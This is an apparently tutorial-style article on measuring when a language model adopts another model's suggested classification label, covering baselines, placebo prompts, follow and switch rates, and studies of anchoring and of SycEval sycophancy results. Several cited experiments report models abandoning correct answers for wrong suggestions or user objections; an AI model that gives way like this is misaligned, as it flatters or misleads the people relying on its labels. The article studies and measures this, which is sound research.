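# Measuring when a language model defers to another model's label: follow rates, net gains and the gap between correct and incorrect suggestions

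## The setting and what has to be recorded

A classification task requires choosing one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, now do a good deal of this work. Often another model has already labelled the item, and its label is included in the prompt, the text the language model receives before it answers. The language model then gives the final label, which may repeat the other model's label or replace it. Measuring deference means finding out how often the language model repeats labels it would not have chosen without seeing them, and whether doing so makes more of the final labels correct.

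A company might sort customer messages into "complaint" and "other". A small classifier, trained on a few thousand old messages, labels every new one. One message reads, "Third time I am writing about this. Wonderful service, as ever." The classifier labels it "other", probably because of the friendly words. The language model receives the message plus a line giving the classifier's label, and answers "complaint". In a separate run without that line, it also answers "complaint". A staff member who read the message filed it as a complaint.

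In this case the language model is the *receiver* and the classifier is the *adviser*, though an adviser can be any kind of model, including another language model. The *suggestion* is the adviser's label as it appears in the prompt, here "other". The receiver's *unaided answer* is the one it gives when the prompt contains no suggestion, and its *final answer* is the one it gives after seeing a suggestion. Both are "complaint" here. The *reference label* is the staff member's label, which scoring treats as correct. "Reference" is a more careful word than "true" because staff misfile messages too, and on some tasks, such as moral judgements, it is doubtful whether a single true label exists.

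*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) uses nearly the same setup, with a language model checking a text classifier's predictions by answering "yes" or "no". When there are only two classes, a "no" identifies the other label, but with more classes it rejects the suggestion without replacing it, which leaves no final answer to score. The receiver should therefore return a label if the experiment is meant to test whether it improves on the adviser.

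### Why each item needs all four labels

Recording the receiver's unaided answer requires a second run, but without it we can't tell whether a suggestion that matches the final answer moved the receiver or whether the receiver would have given that label anyway. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to studies that only count how often people accept an AI system's output, since the count includes people who already agreed with the system as well as those who relied on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same objection to alignment with AI as a measure. Of the 22 experiments it reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure, in which people make their decision in more than one step.

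Without the reference label, the experimenter can still count how often the receiver gives up its own answer, but cannot tell whether those answers were mostly right or mostly wrong.

The log should record whether the prompt included a suggested label and, if so, the label exactly as presented. A company may keep only the final answers and retrain its classifier a month later, after which nobody can recover what label the old version would have given a particular message. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) illustrates why it matters whether the prompt included a suggestion. It compares language models with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item according to the most similar examples in its training data. It counts a "beneficial override" when the language model is right and the classifier is wrong, and a "harmful override" in the opposite case. But the main classification prompt contains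 only the retrieved examples and their labels, not the label the classifier chose. A language model could perhaps infer that label from the examples, but it isn't shown a suggestion to override. The counts therefore describe how two sets of predictions differ and don't support any conclusion about deference.

Similarly, a classifier shapes all the prompts in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026), on predicting which borrowers will default, but its label for the borrower in question does not appear in them. Some prompts list the features that matter most to a random forest (a classifier that pools many decision trees), some use examples close to the forest's decision boundary, and some instruct the language model to act as a trained random forest. These prompts may well raise accuracy, but they give the language model no label to accept or reject.

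The experimenter should store the full prompt, the version of each model, the sampling settings and the list of permitted labels alongside the four labels. The prompt's wording matters because a model can follow the same suggestion more or less often depending on who the prompt says it came from. Replies that contain no permitted label should stay in the log unchanged, because dropping them would leave a different set of items from the one the adviser labelled.

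### Where the measures come from

The arrangement is older than language models. Psychologists have long studied advice with the judge-advisor system, a paradigm usually traced to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*; the standard review of the field is by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*. In its most common form, one person (the judge) estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

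weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If someone estimates the distance between two cities as 400 km, is then advised that it is 500 km, and settles on 430 km, their weight of advice is 30/100, or 0.3. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

There is no such middle ground between labels such as "complaint" and "other". In a two-class task, when the first answer and the advice differ, the formula gives a weight of 1 if the judge switches to the advice and 0 if it keeps its answer. When they match, the judge has no distance to move, so the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The average weight over the remaining items is the share on which the judge switched, which is one form of what researchers on human reliance call the *switch fraction*. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as the frequency with which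 people change their initial answer to adopt the AI's. Some researchers also separate correct from incorrect advice, which leads to ratios of AI reliance and self-reliance.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recorded all four labels in an experiment with people as the receivers. They recruited 1,994 people online and asked each of them about the same forty speed dates. For each date, the subject read a description, predicted whether one of the two daters would want to meet the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then revise their own. The reference label was the preference that the dater had stated at the time.

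A language model can be put in that place just by changing the prompt. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, did so with SuperICL, a method that adds a trained classifier's label and confidence score to the prompt and takes the language model's reply as the final label. They were interested in accuracy, whereas more recent experiments try to explain the receiver's behaviour. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, told an "answering LLM" (large language model) what an "advice LLM" had chosen and how accurate the advice LLM was, and recorded the answering LLM's choice before and after. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four language models 300 questions from each of three data sets, first without advice and then with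 a line reporting what friends, human experts or other LLMs had answered.

In both experiments, the experimenters invented the adviser and wrote its suggestions themselves. Bajaj and Tiganj made theirs agree with the reference label half the time. This is a good method for studying how a receiver reacts to advice, and arguably better than using a real classifier, because the experimenter controls when the advice is wrong. But a company can't use it to find out whether its own classifier and language model do better together, because the experimenter chooses the invented adviser's errors.

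### The running example

The calculations will use an invented set of 1,000 messages, each belonging to one of two classes, "complaint" or "other". The receiver first labels every message unaided, then labels each one again with the adviser's suggestion in the prompt. A *switch* is a message on which the receiver's final answer matches the suggestion but its unaided answer did not.

| Group of items | Unaided answer | Suggestion | Items | Switches | Correct final answers |
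|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | right | right | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Only the adviser right | wrong | right | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Only the receiver right | right | wrong | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Neither right | wrong | wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All items | 700 right | 800 right | 1,000 | 190 | 810 |

The receiver is right on 600 + 100 items unaided, an accuracy of 70%. The adviser is right on 600 + 200, or 80%. When the receiver sees the suggestion, it keeps the shared 600, gains 150 and keeps 60 of the 100 that only it had right. It then has 810 correct answers, an accuracy of 81%.

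The task has only two classes, so on the 100 items where neither model is right, both must have given the same wrong label. The models therefore agree on 700 items and disagree on 300. The example assumes that the receiver never changes its label where they agree. Real receivers sometimes do, but the assumption is plausible. The model that Kumaran and colleagues studied most closely never changed its answer when its first answer was visible and the advice agreed with it.

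The three accuracies alone don't show how often the receiver switches when the adviser is right and how often when the adviser is wrong, so the item-by-item record is needed too. With the first four columns of the table unchanged, a second receiver could switch on 110 of the 200 items where only the adviser is right and on none of the 100 where only the receiver is right. It would end with 600 + 110 + 100 = 810 correct answers. A third receiver could switch on all 200 and on 90 of the 100, and would also end with 600 + 200 + 10 = 810. The same 70%, 80% and 81% therefore fit both a receiver that never gives up a correct answer and one that gives up nearly all the correct answers the adviser disputes. Final accuracy here depends only on the difference between the two switch counts, which is 110 in every case.

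### Tasks with three or more classes

Suppose the company adds a third class, "question". A message has the reference label "complaint", but the receiver's unaided answer is "question" and the suggestion is "other". The table has no row for this case, in which the models disagree and both are wrong. It can occur with three or more classes but not with two, because exactly one of the models must then be right when they disagree.

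The receiver can now switch to "other", which is also wrong, stay with "question", or correctly answer "complaint", which neither model had proposed. A third label can also appear in the other rows. If the suggestion is right, for example, the receiver may abandon its own wrong answer for a different wrong one. A changed answer therefore no longer proves that the receiver took the suggestion, nor does a rejected suggestion prove that it kept its own answer.

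This extra group can be large. In one test, Kumaran and colleagues used factual questions with four options, which the model answered with 40.5% accuracy. The opposing advice was a randomly chosen option other than the model's own. The model's first answer was wrong 59.5% of the time, and in those cases the advice would also be wrong two times in three. The two answers would therefore be different and both wrong on about 40% of all items. A real adviser would probably do better than a random pick, and the share would depend on how often it made the same mistakes as the receiver.

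The log should contain the labels themselves, not just whether each was right or wrong, because when both models are wrong, those marks don't show whether they gave the same label.

### Deferring to a label and routing an item

Engineers also combine models by routing or cascading, and some of the literature uses the word "defer" for this. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines *routing* as a single decision that sends a query to one model out of a pool. The router is separate from the models it chooses between. In *cascading*, a smaller model tries first, and the system escalates to a larger one if the first response looks inadequate. A cascade involves deference in the present sense only if the larger model's prompt includes the smaller model's label, which makes the larger model a receiver with a suggestion.

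The phrase *learning to defer* comes from Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*. Their model can either predict or say PASS, in which case an outside decision-maker, such as a doctor, answers instead. They write the output of the whole system as

Ŷ = (1 − s) Ŷ_M + s Ŷ_D

where Ŷ_M is the model's prediction, Ŷ_D is the decision-maker's, and s is 1 for a PASS and 0 otherwise. The model sets s without seeing what the decision-maker will answer on that item. To defer, in this sense, is to hand over the item. A receiver that defers to a label has the other model's answer in front of it and remains responsible for the final one.

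In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 participants predicted whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. Some saw the AI's prediction before making their own final one, and others had to decide, without seeing it, whether to delegate the case to the AI. The researchers regarded blind delegation as the stricter test of trust. The two conditions also call for different judgments, because participants who cannot see the prediction have to judge how good the AI is on cases of that sort, while those who can see it may instead judge whether it looks right.

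The two arrangements can also occur one after the other. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a policy that picks both an expert and a source of advice for that expert, before anyone has seen the advice. This first step is routing. The chosen expert then predicts from the input and the advice. If the expert is a language model and the advice is another model's label, this second step is the setting described here.

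The difference matters for measurement because an analyst can calculate a router's accuracy from stored answers, but has to run a receiver with the suggestions in its prompt to see when it switches. In the running example, the stored answers show that a router that sent every message to the adviser would score 80%. But an analyst couldn't work out from the receiver's unaided answers and the adviser's labels that the receiver would switch on 150 of the 200 items and on 40 of the 100.

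## Designing the comparison: baselines, suggestions and wording

The difference between the receiver's unaided and final answers measures the effect of the suggestion only if nothing else differs between the two runs. Even seemingly minor choices, such as where the prompt asks for a one-word answer, can change the result.

### Unaided answers and exact repeats

The experimenter should collect unaided answers in a fresh call whose prompt contains neither the suggestion nor anything from another run. Bajaj and Tiganj used the same core prompt throughout and put the line about other people's answers at the end, so that deleting it gave the baseline. This separation is cleaner than anything possible with people, who remember their first answer when asked again.

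A baseline without suggestions also shows how much of the gap between good and bad suggestions comes from the good ones helping and how much from the bad ones doing harm. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave language models directions for finding a goal on a map. On two small maps, 42 model versions reached the goal in 78.8% of attempts with helpful directions and 3.8% with misleading ones. The researchers then ran three models on 96 new maps and added attempts without directions. When GPT-4.1-mini could see only its immediate surroundings, it succeeded in 31 of 192 attempts without directions, all 192 with helpful directions and 38 of 192 with misleading ones, so nearly the whole gap for that model came from the helpful directions.

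The next step is to run the unaided prompt again, word for word, to see how often answers change on their own. Satla and Nagaraj did this in a separate test on public reasoning questions. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 correctly, and again 39 of 50 after the researchers changed the identifiers of the answer options. Yet 11 answers had changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. An exact repeat of the original prompt changed four. The measure they use is

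excess changes = share changed by the new prompt − share changed by an exact repeat

which here is 11/50 − 4/50, or 14 percentage points. They picked this case afterwards as an illustration, but it isn't a freak. Across ten other model versions, reordering the options changed 113 of 500 answers and exact repetition changed 26.

The same subtraction applies to suggestions. The receiver in the running example switches on 190 of the 300 messages where the two models disagree. Suppose repeating the unaided prompt exactly changed 15 of those 300 labels. With only two classes, all 15 would change to the adviser's label, even though the receiver never saw it. The suggestion would then explain about 175 of the 190 switches.

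Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable next word, reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two language models that grade other models' answers. Their verdicts flipped in 2.8% and 7.9% of repeated trials at temperature 0, compared with 13.3% and 13.9% at temperature 1. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a grader that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0, while Chen and Qian (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found changes on only 0.7% to 2.7% of items. These rates vary too much for a figure from someone else's experiment to be of much use.

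Chen and Qian also reworded their prompts without changing the meaning, and the scores varied 11 to 58 times as much as they did between exact reruns. An exact rerun therefore can't show how much an added line would affect the receiver, whatever the line says. To measure that, the experimenter needs a placebo line of about the same length, in the same place, that mentions the adviser but gives no label.

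### Real errors or planted ones

The suggestions can come from a real adviser, or the experimenter can write them and decide which are wrong. The main argument for a real adviser is that models tend to make the same mistakes. When models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is larger among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. A small classifier may share fewer mistakes with the receiver than another language model would, but both are likely to have difficulty with a sarcastic complaint.

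Planting errors at random removes this overlap. In the running example, the adviser makes 200 errors, 100 of them on messages the receiver also gets wrong. If an experimenter scattered 200 errors at random, about 140 would fall on the receiver's 700 correct messages and 60 on its 300 incorrect ones. The suggestion would then be right on 240 of the receiver's mistakes, compared with 200 for the real adviser. If the receiver switched at the same rates as before (75% when only the adviser is right, 40% when only the receiver is right), it would finish with 560 + 180 + 84 = 824 correct answers, an accuracy of 82.4% compared with 81% with the real adviser.

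The switch rates would probably change too. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) first found the wrong answer that each model most often gave to an arithmetic problem when unaided. They then suggested either that number or another wrong number about as far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own typical mistake in 65.4% of trials and the other wrong numbers in 6.4%. All nine models in this test adopted their own mistakes more often, though the difference was only 6 points for Qwen3-4B, which accepted almost everything. A receiver could therefore reject most random errors but accept many from an adviser that makes the same mistakes it does. With two classes there is only one possible wrong label, but planting it at random still puts it on many messages that the receiver is sure about.

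Planted errors still have advantages. An adviser that is 95% accurate makes only 50 wrong suggestions in 1,000 messages, too few for a precise estimate of how often the receiver accepts them. An experimenter who writes the suggestions can make half of them wrong. The receiver can also label the same message once with the right suggestion and once with a wrong one, so that differences in difficulty between messages cancel out.

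With two classes, an experimenter can easily get both real and planted errors by running each message twice, once with the adviser's actual label and once with the opposite one. The two sets of results should be kept separate, because only the runs with actual labels estimate the accuracy the company would get.

### Before or after the receiver has answered

The suggestion can arrive with the message or after the receiver has answered. If it arrives after, the earlier answer may be visible or hidden. Kumaran and colleagues tested both versions by leaving the first answer in the conversation or replacing it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. The same model could therefore appear fairly resistant to advice or highly deferential,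 depending on which version is used. The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, which suggests that the effect depends on the answer being presented as the model's own.

The test should match the arrangement that the company will use. If the classifier's label arrives together with the message, a single prompt is the right test because the receiver has not yet committed to an answer. If the software asks for an answer and then for a reconsideration, the second prompt should show the earlier answer. That design also needs a condition in which the receiver answers a second time without the adviser's label, as in the neutral-advice condition of Kumaran and colleagues.

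An experimenter who compares the two timings has to check that the prompts don't also differ in wording. The SycEval benchmark measures sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give way when a user objects to its answer. Its published result was that objections raised before the model answers cause more sycophancy than objections raised afterwards (61.75% against 56.52% on mathematics questions). In an audit of the benchmark, *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that the prompts differ in more than timing. In the basic late version, the user tells the model it is wrong without proposing another answer, whereas in the early version the user has to name an answer because the model hasn't given one yet.

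They therefore added the missing arm, in which the user objects after the model has answered and names an answer. Comparing it with the original late objection isolates the effect of naming an answer, and comparing it with the early objection is meant to isolate the effect of timing. They measured the follow rate, which here is the share of sampled answers that match the one the user asserted. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

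| Model and task | Naming an answer | Objecting early instead of late, answer named in both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The free-form rows pool four strengths of objection, from a bare objection to one with an invented citation. For Llama-3.1-8B, naming an answer raised following by 49.5 points at the weakest strength and 47.5 at the next. At the two strongest, where SycEval's late prompt already names an answer, the increase was only a few points and not significant. In all the other tests, naming raised following by 14.1 to 49.5 points. The effect faded just where both prompts named an answer, which is strong evidence that naming caused the increase.

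The evidence on timing is weaker. When both prompts named an answer, the published effect reversed in three of the five conditions, but those three cover only two models, and the effect did not reverse for Qwen3-4B in either format. All the models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. The matched prompts still differ in phrasing. In the multiple-choice version, the early prompt is a question about why the answer is X, while the late prompt is a statement that the answer is X and the model is wrong. The audit shows that SycEval's comparison can't support a conclusion about timing, but it doesn't establish that the reversed effect holds for models in general.

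Gupta and colleagues also tested the position of the instruction to reply with a single letter. On 36 questions that both models answered correctly unaided, moving it from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The difference between the two models has a p-value of 0.0059, which is not significant under the strictest correction for the number of tests, and the wording of the instruction changed slightly with its position. In the free-form task, they moved a sentence without changing its wording, and following fell by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changed in Qwen3-4B. I would not trust any of these numbers to predict another model's behaviour, but keeping the instruction in one place takes no extra work.

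All of these objections come from a user, not from another model, and the effects may well differ in size for a classifier's label. The same problem can still arise, because it comes from how the prompts are built. Suppose an experimenter compares an early prompt that gives the classifier's label as "other" with a late one that says only that a classifier disagrees. With two classes, both prompts imply the same label, but only the early one contains the word "other". As in SycEval, any difference in how often the model follows the label might then come from the wording and not from the timing.

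### Why one answer per message may not be enough

Gupta and colleagues drew 20 answers per question in each arm, at temperature 0.7. Taking a single greedy answer, at temperature 0, takes less compute, but that answer changes only when the suggestion changes which label is most likely. Suppose the receiver would label a certain complaint "other" with probability 0.05 unaided and 0.40 with the suggestion. The greedy answer is "complaint" both times, so the log shows no effect even though the wrong label has become eight times as likely. On another message, a shift from 0.48 to 0.52 is enough to flip the answer.

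Kawada and Kellis observed this threshold directly. The greedy answer was the suggested number in 78% to 100% of trials where that number's probability was above one half, and in 2% to 7% of trials where its probability was below one half, depending on the model.

If the company will run its receiver greedily, one greedy answer per message fairly measures what customers will get. Repeated samples show how close the receiver is to changing its answer. They also give a better estimate of its unaided answer, which matters when the analyst later selects messages based on that answer. Some providers report the probability of each possible label, which gives the same information in one call. Bajaj and Tiganj could get these probabilities for only one of their four models.

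### What the prompt says about the adviser

A suggestion may come with the adviser's confidence in that label, the adviser's overall accuracy, or a description of the adviser, and any of these can change how often the receiver follows it. Bajaj and Tiganj attributed the same wrong answers to nine experts or to nine other language models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the receivers gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it was credited to experts and 16.0% when it was credited to language models. They got 10% to 12% of the questions wrong without any advice, so crediting the answer to language models seems to have added only about 5 points.

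In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic experiment, models adopted wrong answers more often when they came as tool output than when they came from a user. Even within a user's message, all nine models adopted wrong answers more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of 17.6 points. The tool's name made little difference.

Describing the source of a suggestion doesn't always affect the final label. Satla and Nagaraj told models that a proposed answer was either their own or another model's. Models rated the same text about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own. But in a test of 18 versions on public questions, the attribution changed how often they corrected a wrong proposal by only 0.11 percentage points, with an interval from −1.25 to 1.45. An experiment on deference should therefore record the final label rather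 than rely on a rating of the suggestion.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) offers a useful template for testing such descriptions. Language models compared two summaries whose text stayed fixed while the authorship labels were absent, true, reversed, or replaced by an uninformative badge. In a fifth condition, the models judged the summaries under reversed labels, then learned the true ones and judged again. With an ordinary prompt, they revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts. But no condition asked for a second verdict with the labels unchanged, so it's unclear how much of the revision the corrected labels caused.

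The main test should describe the adviser truthfully, in the words the company will use. It is reasonable to include the adviser's confidence score, which may give the receiver information it cannot get from the message. An arm without the score is also worth running, because if the receiver accepts correct suggestions more readily than incorrect ones only when the score is included, it may be relying on the adviser's assessment of the message rather than its own.

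### Replies without a usable label

Some replies will contain no permitted label, or two of them, or will stop at the length limit. The rule for scoring these replies has to be fixed before anyone looks at the results, because failures may be more common in one arm than in another. In the free-form test by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen3-4B hit the length limit in 21% of replies with the format instruction in one position and 38% with it in the other. They counted a cut-off reply as not following the user, which alone could have made position appear to have an effect. When they adjusted for the cut-offs, the estimated difference between the models hardly changed.

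A worse case occurred in Satla and Nagaraj's map experiment. With the whole map visible, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the goal in 9 of 192 attempts without directions and 11 of 192 with misleading ones. The other 183 and 181 attempts ended because a reply was cut off, so the comparison gives almost no evidence of how misleading directions affect the model.

The best general rule is to keep unusable replies as a separate category, report their number in each arm, and calculate bounds by counting them first one way and then the other. Satla and Nagaraj did this for Command A, another model in the experiment. Misleading directions lowered its success by 18.75 points. Under the most extreme assumptions about doubtful attempts, its success still fell by at least 15.10 points and at most 29.17.

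A company's software may also fall back on the classifier's label when the receiver's reply is unusable. That label should count toward the whole system's accuracy, but not as the receiver following the suggestion, because the receiver gave no label.

### A minimal set of arms

Five arms cover most of these points for a two-class task. Every prompt contains the message, the permitted labels and the format instruction in the same order, and only one line differs between arms.

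| Arm | Added line | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | Gives the unaided answer |
| Exact repeat | None | Shows how often answers change on their own |
| Placebo | "A classifier has also processed this message." | Shows the effect of an extra line that mentions the adviser |
| Actual suggestion | "A classifier labelled this message: other." | Gives the final answer, with the adviser's real errors |
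| Opposite suggestion | The same line with the other label | Shows each message with both a right and a wrong suggestion |

The difference between the actual-suggestion and unaided arms is the practical effect of adding the adviser. The difference between the actual-suggestion and placebo arms is closer to the effect of the label itself. Each call should start with a fresh context, and calls from different arms should run in mixed order so that if the provider changes the model partway through, the change affects all arms alike.

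On 1,000 messages this takes 5,000 calls with one answer each. Drawing 20 answers per message in each arm would take 100,000 calls, but doing so on a random 200 messages takes only 20,000. If even 5,000 is too many, the arms to keep are the unaided one, the exact repeat and the actual suggestion. With three or more classes, "opposite" no longer identifies a single label, so the experimenter has to choose a wrong one. The wrong label that the receiver most often gives unaided makes a hard test, and a random wrong label usually makes an easier one, so it is worth running both.

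## Follow rates and what they are divided by

The simplest measure is the *follow rate*, the share of items on which the final answer equals the suggestion. It means little unless the analyst states which items are in the denominator. In the running example, the follow rate is 94%, 89%, 70%, 63% or 40%, depending on that choice.

### Agreement, and following correct and incorrect suggestions

Over all items, the follow rate is the *overall agreement*:

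overall agreement = items where the final answer equals the suggestion / all items

The receiver ends up with the adviser's label on the 600 messages where both were right, on its 190 switches, and on the 100 messages where both were wrong. That makes 890 of 1,000, or 89%. The same count can be split by whether the suggestion was right:

follow rate on correct suggestions = correct suggestions followed / all correct suggestions = (600 + 150) / 800 = 93.75%

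follow rate on incorrect suggestions = incorrect suggestions followed / all incorrect suggestions = (40 + 100) / 200 = 70%

The difference between these two follow rates, 23.75 percentage points, is the *raw follow gap*. An *override* is a final answer that differs from the suggestion. The receiver therefore overrides 6.25% of correct suggestions and 30% of incorrect ones.

None of these figures is evidence of deference, because the receiver's unaided answers already match the adviser's labels on 700 messages. A receiver that ignored every suggestion would still show 70% agreement and would appear to "follow" half of the adviser's errors. This problem gets worse as models become more accurate. If the receiver and the adviser are each 95% accurate, both must be right on at least 90% of items, so they agree at least that often even if the receiver ignores every suggestion. The receiver in the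 running example agrees slightly less than 90% of the time, even though it changed 190 labels to match the adviser.

People also match advice more often than they change their answers to follow it. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), 249 people answered logical reasoning questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and could revise their own. Their final answers matched the advice 66.5% of the time. When their first answer had differed from the advice, they switched to the advice 45.3% of the time.

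### The switch rate

The second of those figures is a *switch rate*, the switch fraction described earlier. It leaves out every item on which the receiver already agreed:

switch rate = switches / items where the unaided answer differs from the suggestion = 190 / 300 = 63.3%

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own.

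The switch rate still mixes good switches with bad ones. In the running example, the receiver switches on 150 of the 200 items (75%) where only the adviser is right and on 40 of the 100 (40%) where only the receiver is right. In *Knowing About Knowing*, people who had underestimated their own scores switched on 50% of disagreements, and people who had judged their scores accurately switched on 53%. But when they had been right and the advice wrong, the underestimators kept their answer 67% of the time and the accurate group 41%. The comparison is partly circular, since the groups were formed from scores on the same questions, but it shows that groups with similar switch rates can handle bad advice very differently.

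Researchers who study human reliance on AI call the 75% *relative AI reliance*. Their *relative self-reliance* is the share of correct answers that the receiver keeps against wrong advice, here 60%. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten reported the first measure and nine the second. Thirteen reported "over-reliance", which is harder to interpret because its denominator varies. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts every wrong final answer given after wrong advice, which in the running example is 140 of 200, or 70%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts how often the person switched after initially disagreeing with a wrong AI, which gives 40 of 100, or 40%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 40 items by all 300 disagreements and gives 13.3%. This last figure also depends on the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser were right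 on more of the disputed items, the figure would fall even if the receiver accepted wrong suggestions just as readily.

With three or more classes, a model can change its answer without switching to the suggested one, though in some experiments nearly all changes are switches. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined 51 cases in which a language model's answer changed after a wrong message from another model, and in 49 of them the new answer matched the other model's particular mistake. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), 98% of the wrong answers given after a short note with wrong advice were the option recommended in the note.

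### Induced following

*Induced following* keeps the full set of items and subtracts the matches that would have occurred anyway:

induced following = follow rate with the suggestion shown − share of unaided answers that already match it

Induced following is the follow rate minus the rate at which unaided answers already match the suggestion, with both rates calculated over the same items. On the 800 items with correct suggestions, the follow rate is 93.75% and 600 unaided answers (75%) already match, so induced following is 18.75 percentage points. On the 200 items with incorrect suggestions, the follow rate is 70% and 100 unaided answers (50%) already match, so induced following is 20 points.

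By this measure, wrong suggestions moved the receiver slightly more often than right ones, although its switch rate was much lower for wrong suggestions (40% against 75%). The two results are consistent because the receiver had more room to move on the wrong suggestions. It had disputed half of them, but only a quarter of the correct ones:

induced following = share of suggestions initially disputed × switch rate

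Induced following is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for correct suggestions and 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 for incorrect ones. If the receiver sometimes abandons a label on which both models had agreed, those items have to be subtracted. Induced following measures the share of labels that the suggestions changed, while the switch rate measures how often the receiver adopted a suggestion that differed from its own initial label.

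Induced following needs only two rates, so it also works when nobody recorded a first answer before the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies this approach to data where one group of people saw the AI's recommendation and a control group did not. For each case, it divides the actual change by the potential for change, which is the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI. On the running example, this recovers the switch rates of 75% (18.75/25) and 40% (20/50). The method sets a case's value to zero if people moved away from the advice. An analyst with repeated samples from a language model should keep the negative values. Otherwise, random movements toward the suggestion count in full while random movements away count as zero, so noise alone produces a positive average.

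The result of the subtraction depends on the baseline. *Position Matters More Than Channel* tests the same advice in several contexts, and for each one it subtracts the error rate measured in a control with only the advice deleted. Each context needs its own baseline because the context can change the error rate by itself.

### Rechecking a classifier's compliance labels

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which this baseline changes the result considerably. The data were 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. A classifier based on Llama-3-8B had labelled each sample "compliant", "drifting" or prohibited. Judged against human labels, it was right on 219 and wrong on 222. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 to judge the same samples.

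GPT-4.1 worked on the 222 errors under three conditions. The first prompt contained no history, the second added a notice that the submission was a revision, and the third included that notice, an attempt number and the classifier's wrong label.

| GPT-4.1's answer | No history | Revision notice | Revision notice, attempt number and wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong label as the classifier | 65.77% | 65.77% | 81.53% |
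| Correct label | 21.62% | 22.97% | 11.26% |

The 81.53% follow rate overstates the classifier's influence, because GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label on 65.77% of the items without seeing it. Induced following is therefore only about 16 points. Matches with the classifier rose from 146 to 181, while correct answers fell from 48 to 25 and answers with the remaining wrong label fell from 28 to 16. The drop in correct answers accounts for about two thirds of the net increase in matches.

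Sixteen points is still a large effect, because GPT-4.1 had disagreed with the classifier on only 76 of these items. The net movement of 35 items is 46% of those 76.

The researchers planted one of the two wrong labels for each of the 219 samples that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's agreement with the planted label rose from 11.42% to 18.72%, and its accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of the samples correctly without the history, and it switched to the planted label on 17 of them (10.2%, 95% interval 5.9% to 15.1%) when that label appeared in the prompt.

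The net movement was 16 of the 194 items on which GPT-4.1 had not already given the planted label, or about 8%, compared with 46% for the classifier's real errors. This fits the finding of Kawada and Kellis that models more readily accept mistakes they tend to make themselves. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 may have been less sure of its answers on the set with the classifier's real errors, where it was right only about a fifth of the time without help, compared with three quarters on the set with planted labels. Planting random wrong labels on the first set as well would have helped to separate the two explanations.

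The researchers also tried telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the history or to reason step by step. On the first set, it corrected 22.52% of the errors under either instruction when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. The baselines without the label differed, at 29.73% when GPT-4.1 was told to disregard the history and 36.94% when it was told to reason step by step, so showing the label lowered the correction rate by about 7 and 14 points respectively. On the second set, accuracy under the instruction to disregard the history was 74.43% with or without the planted label, though the interval for the change runs from about −5 to +5 points.

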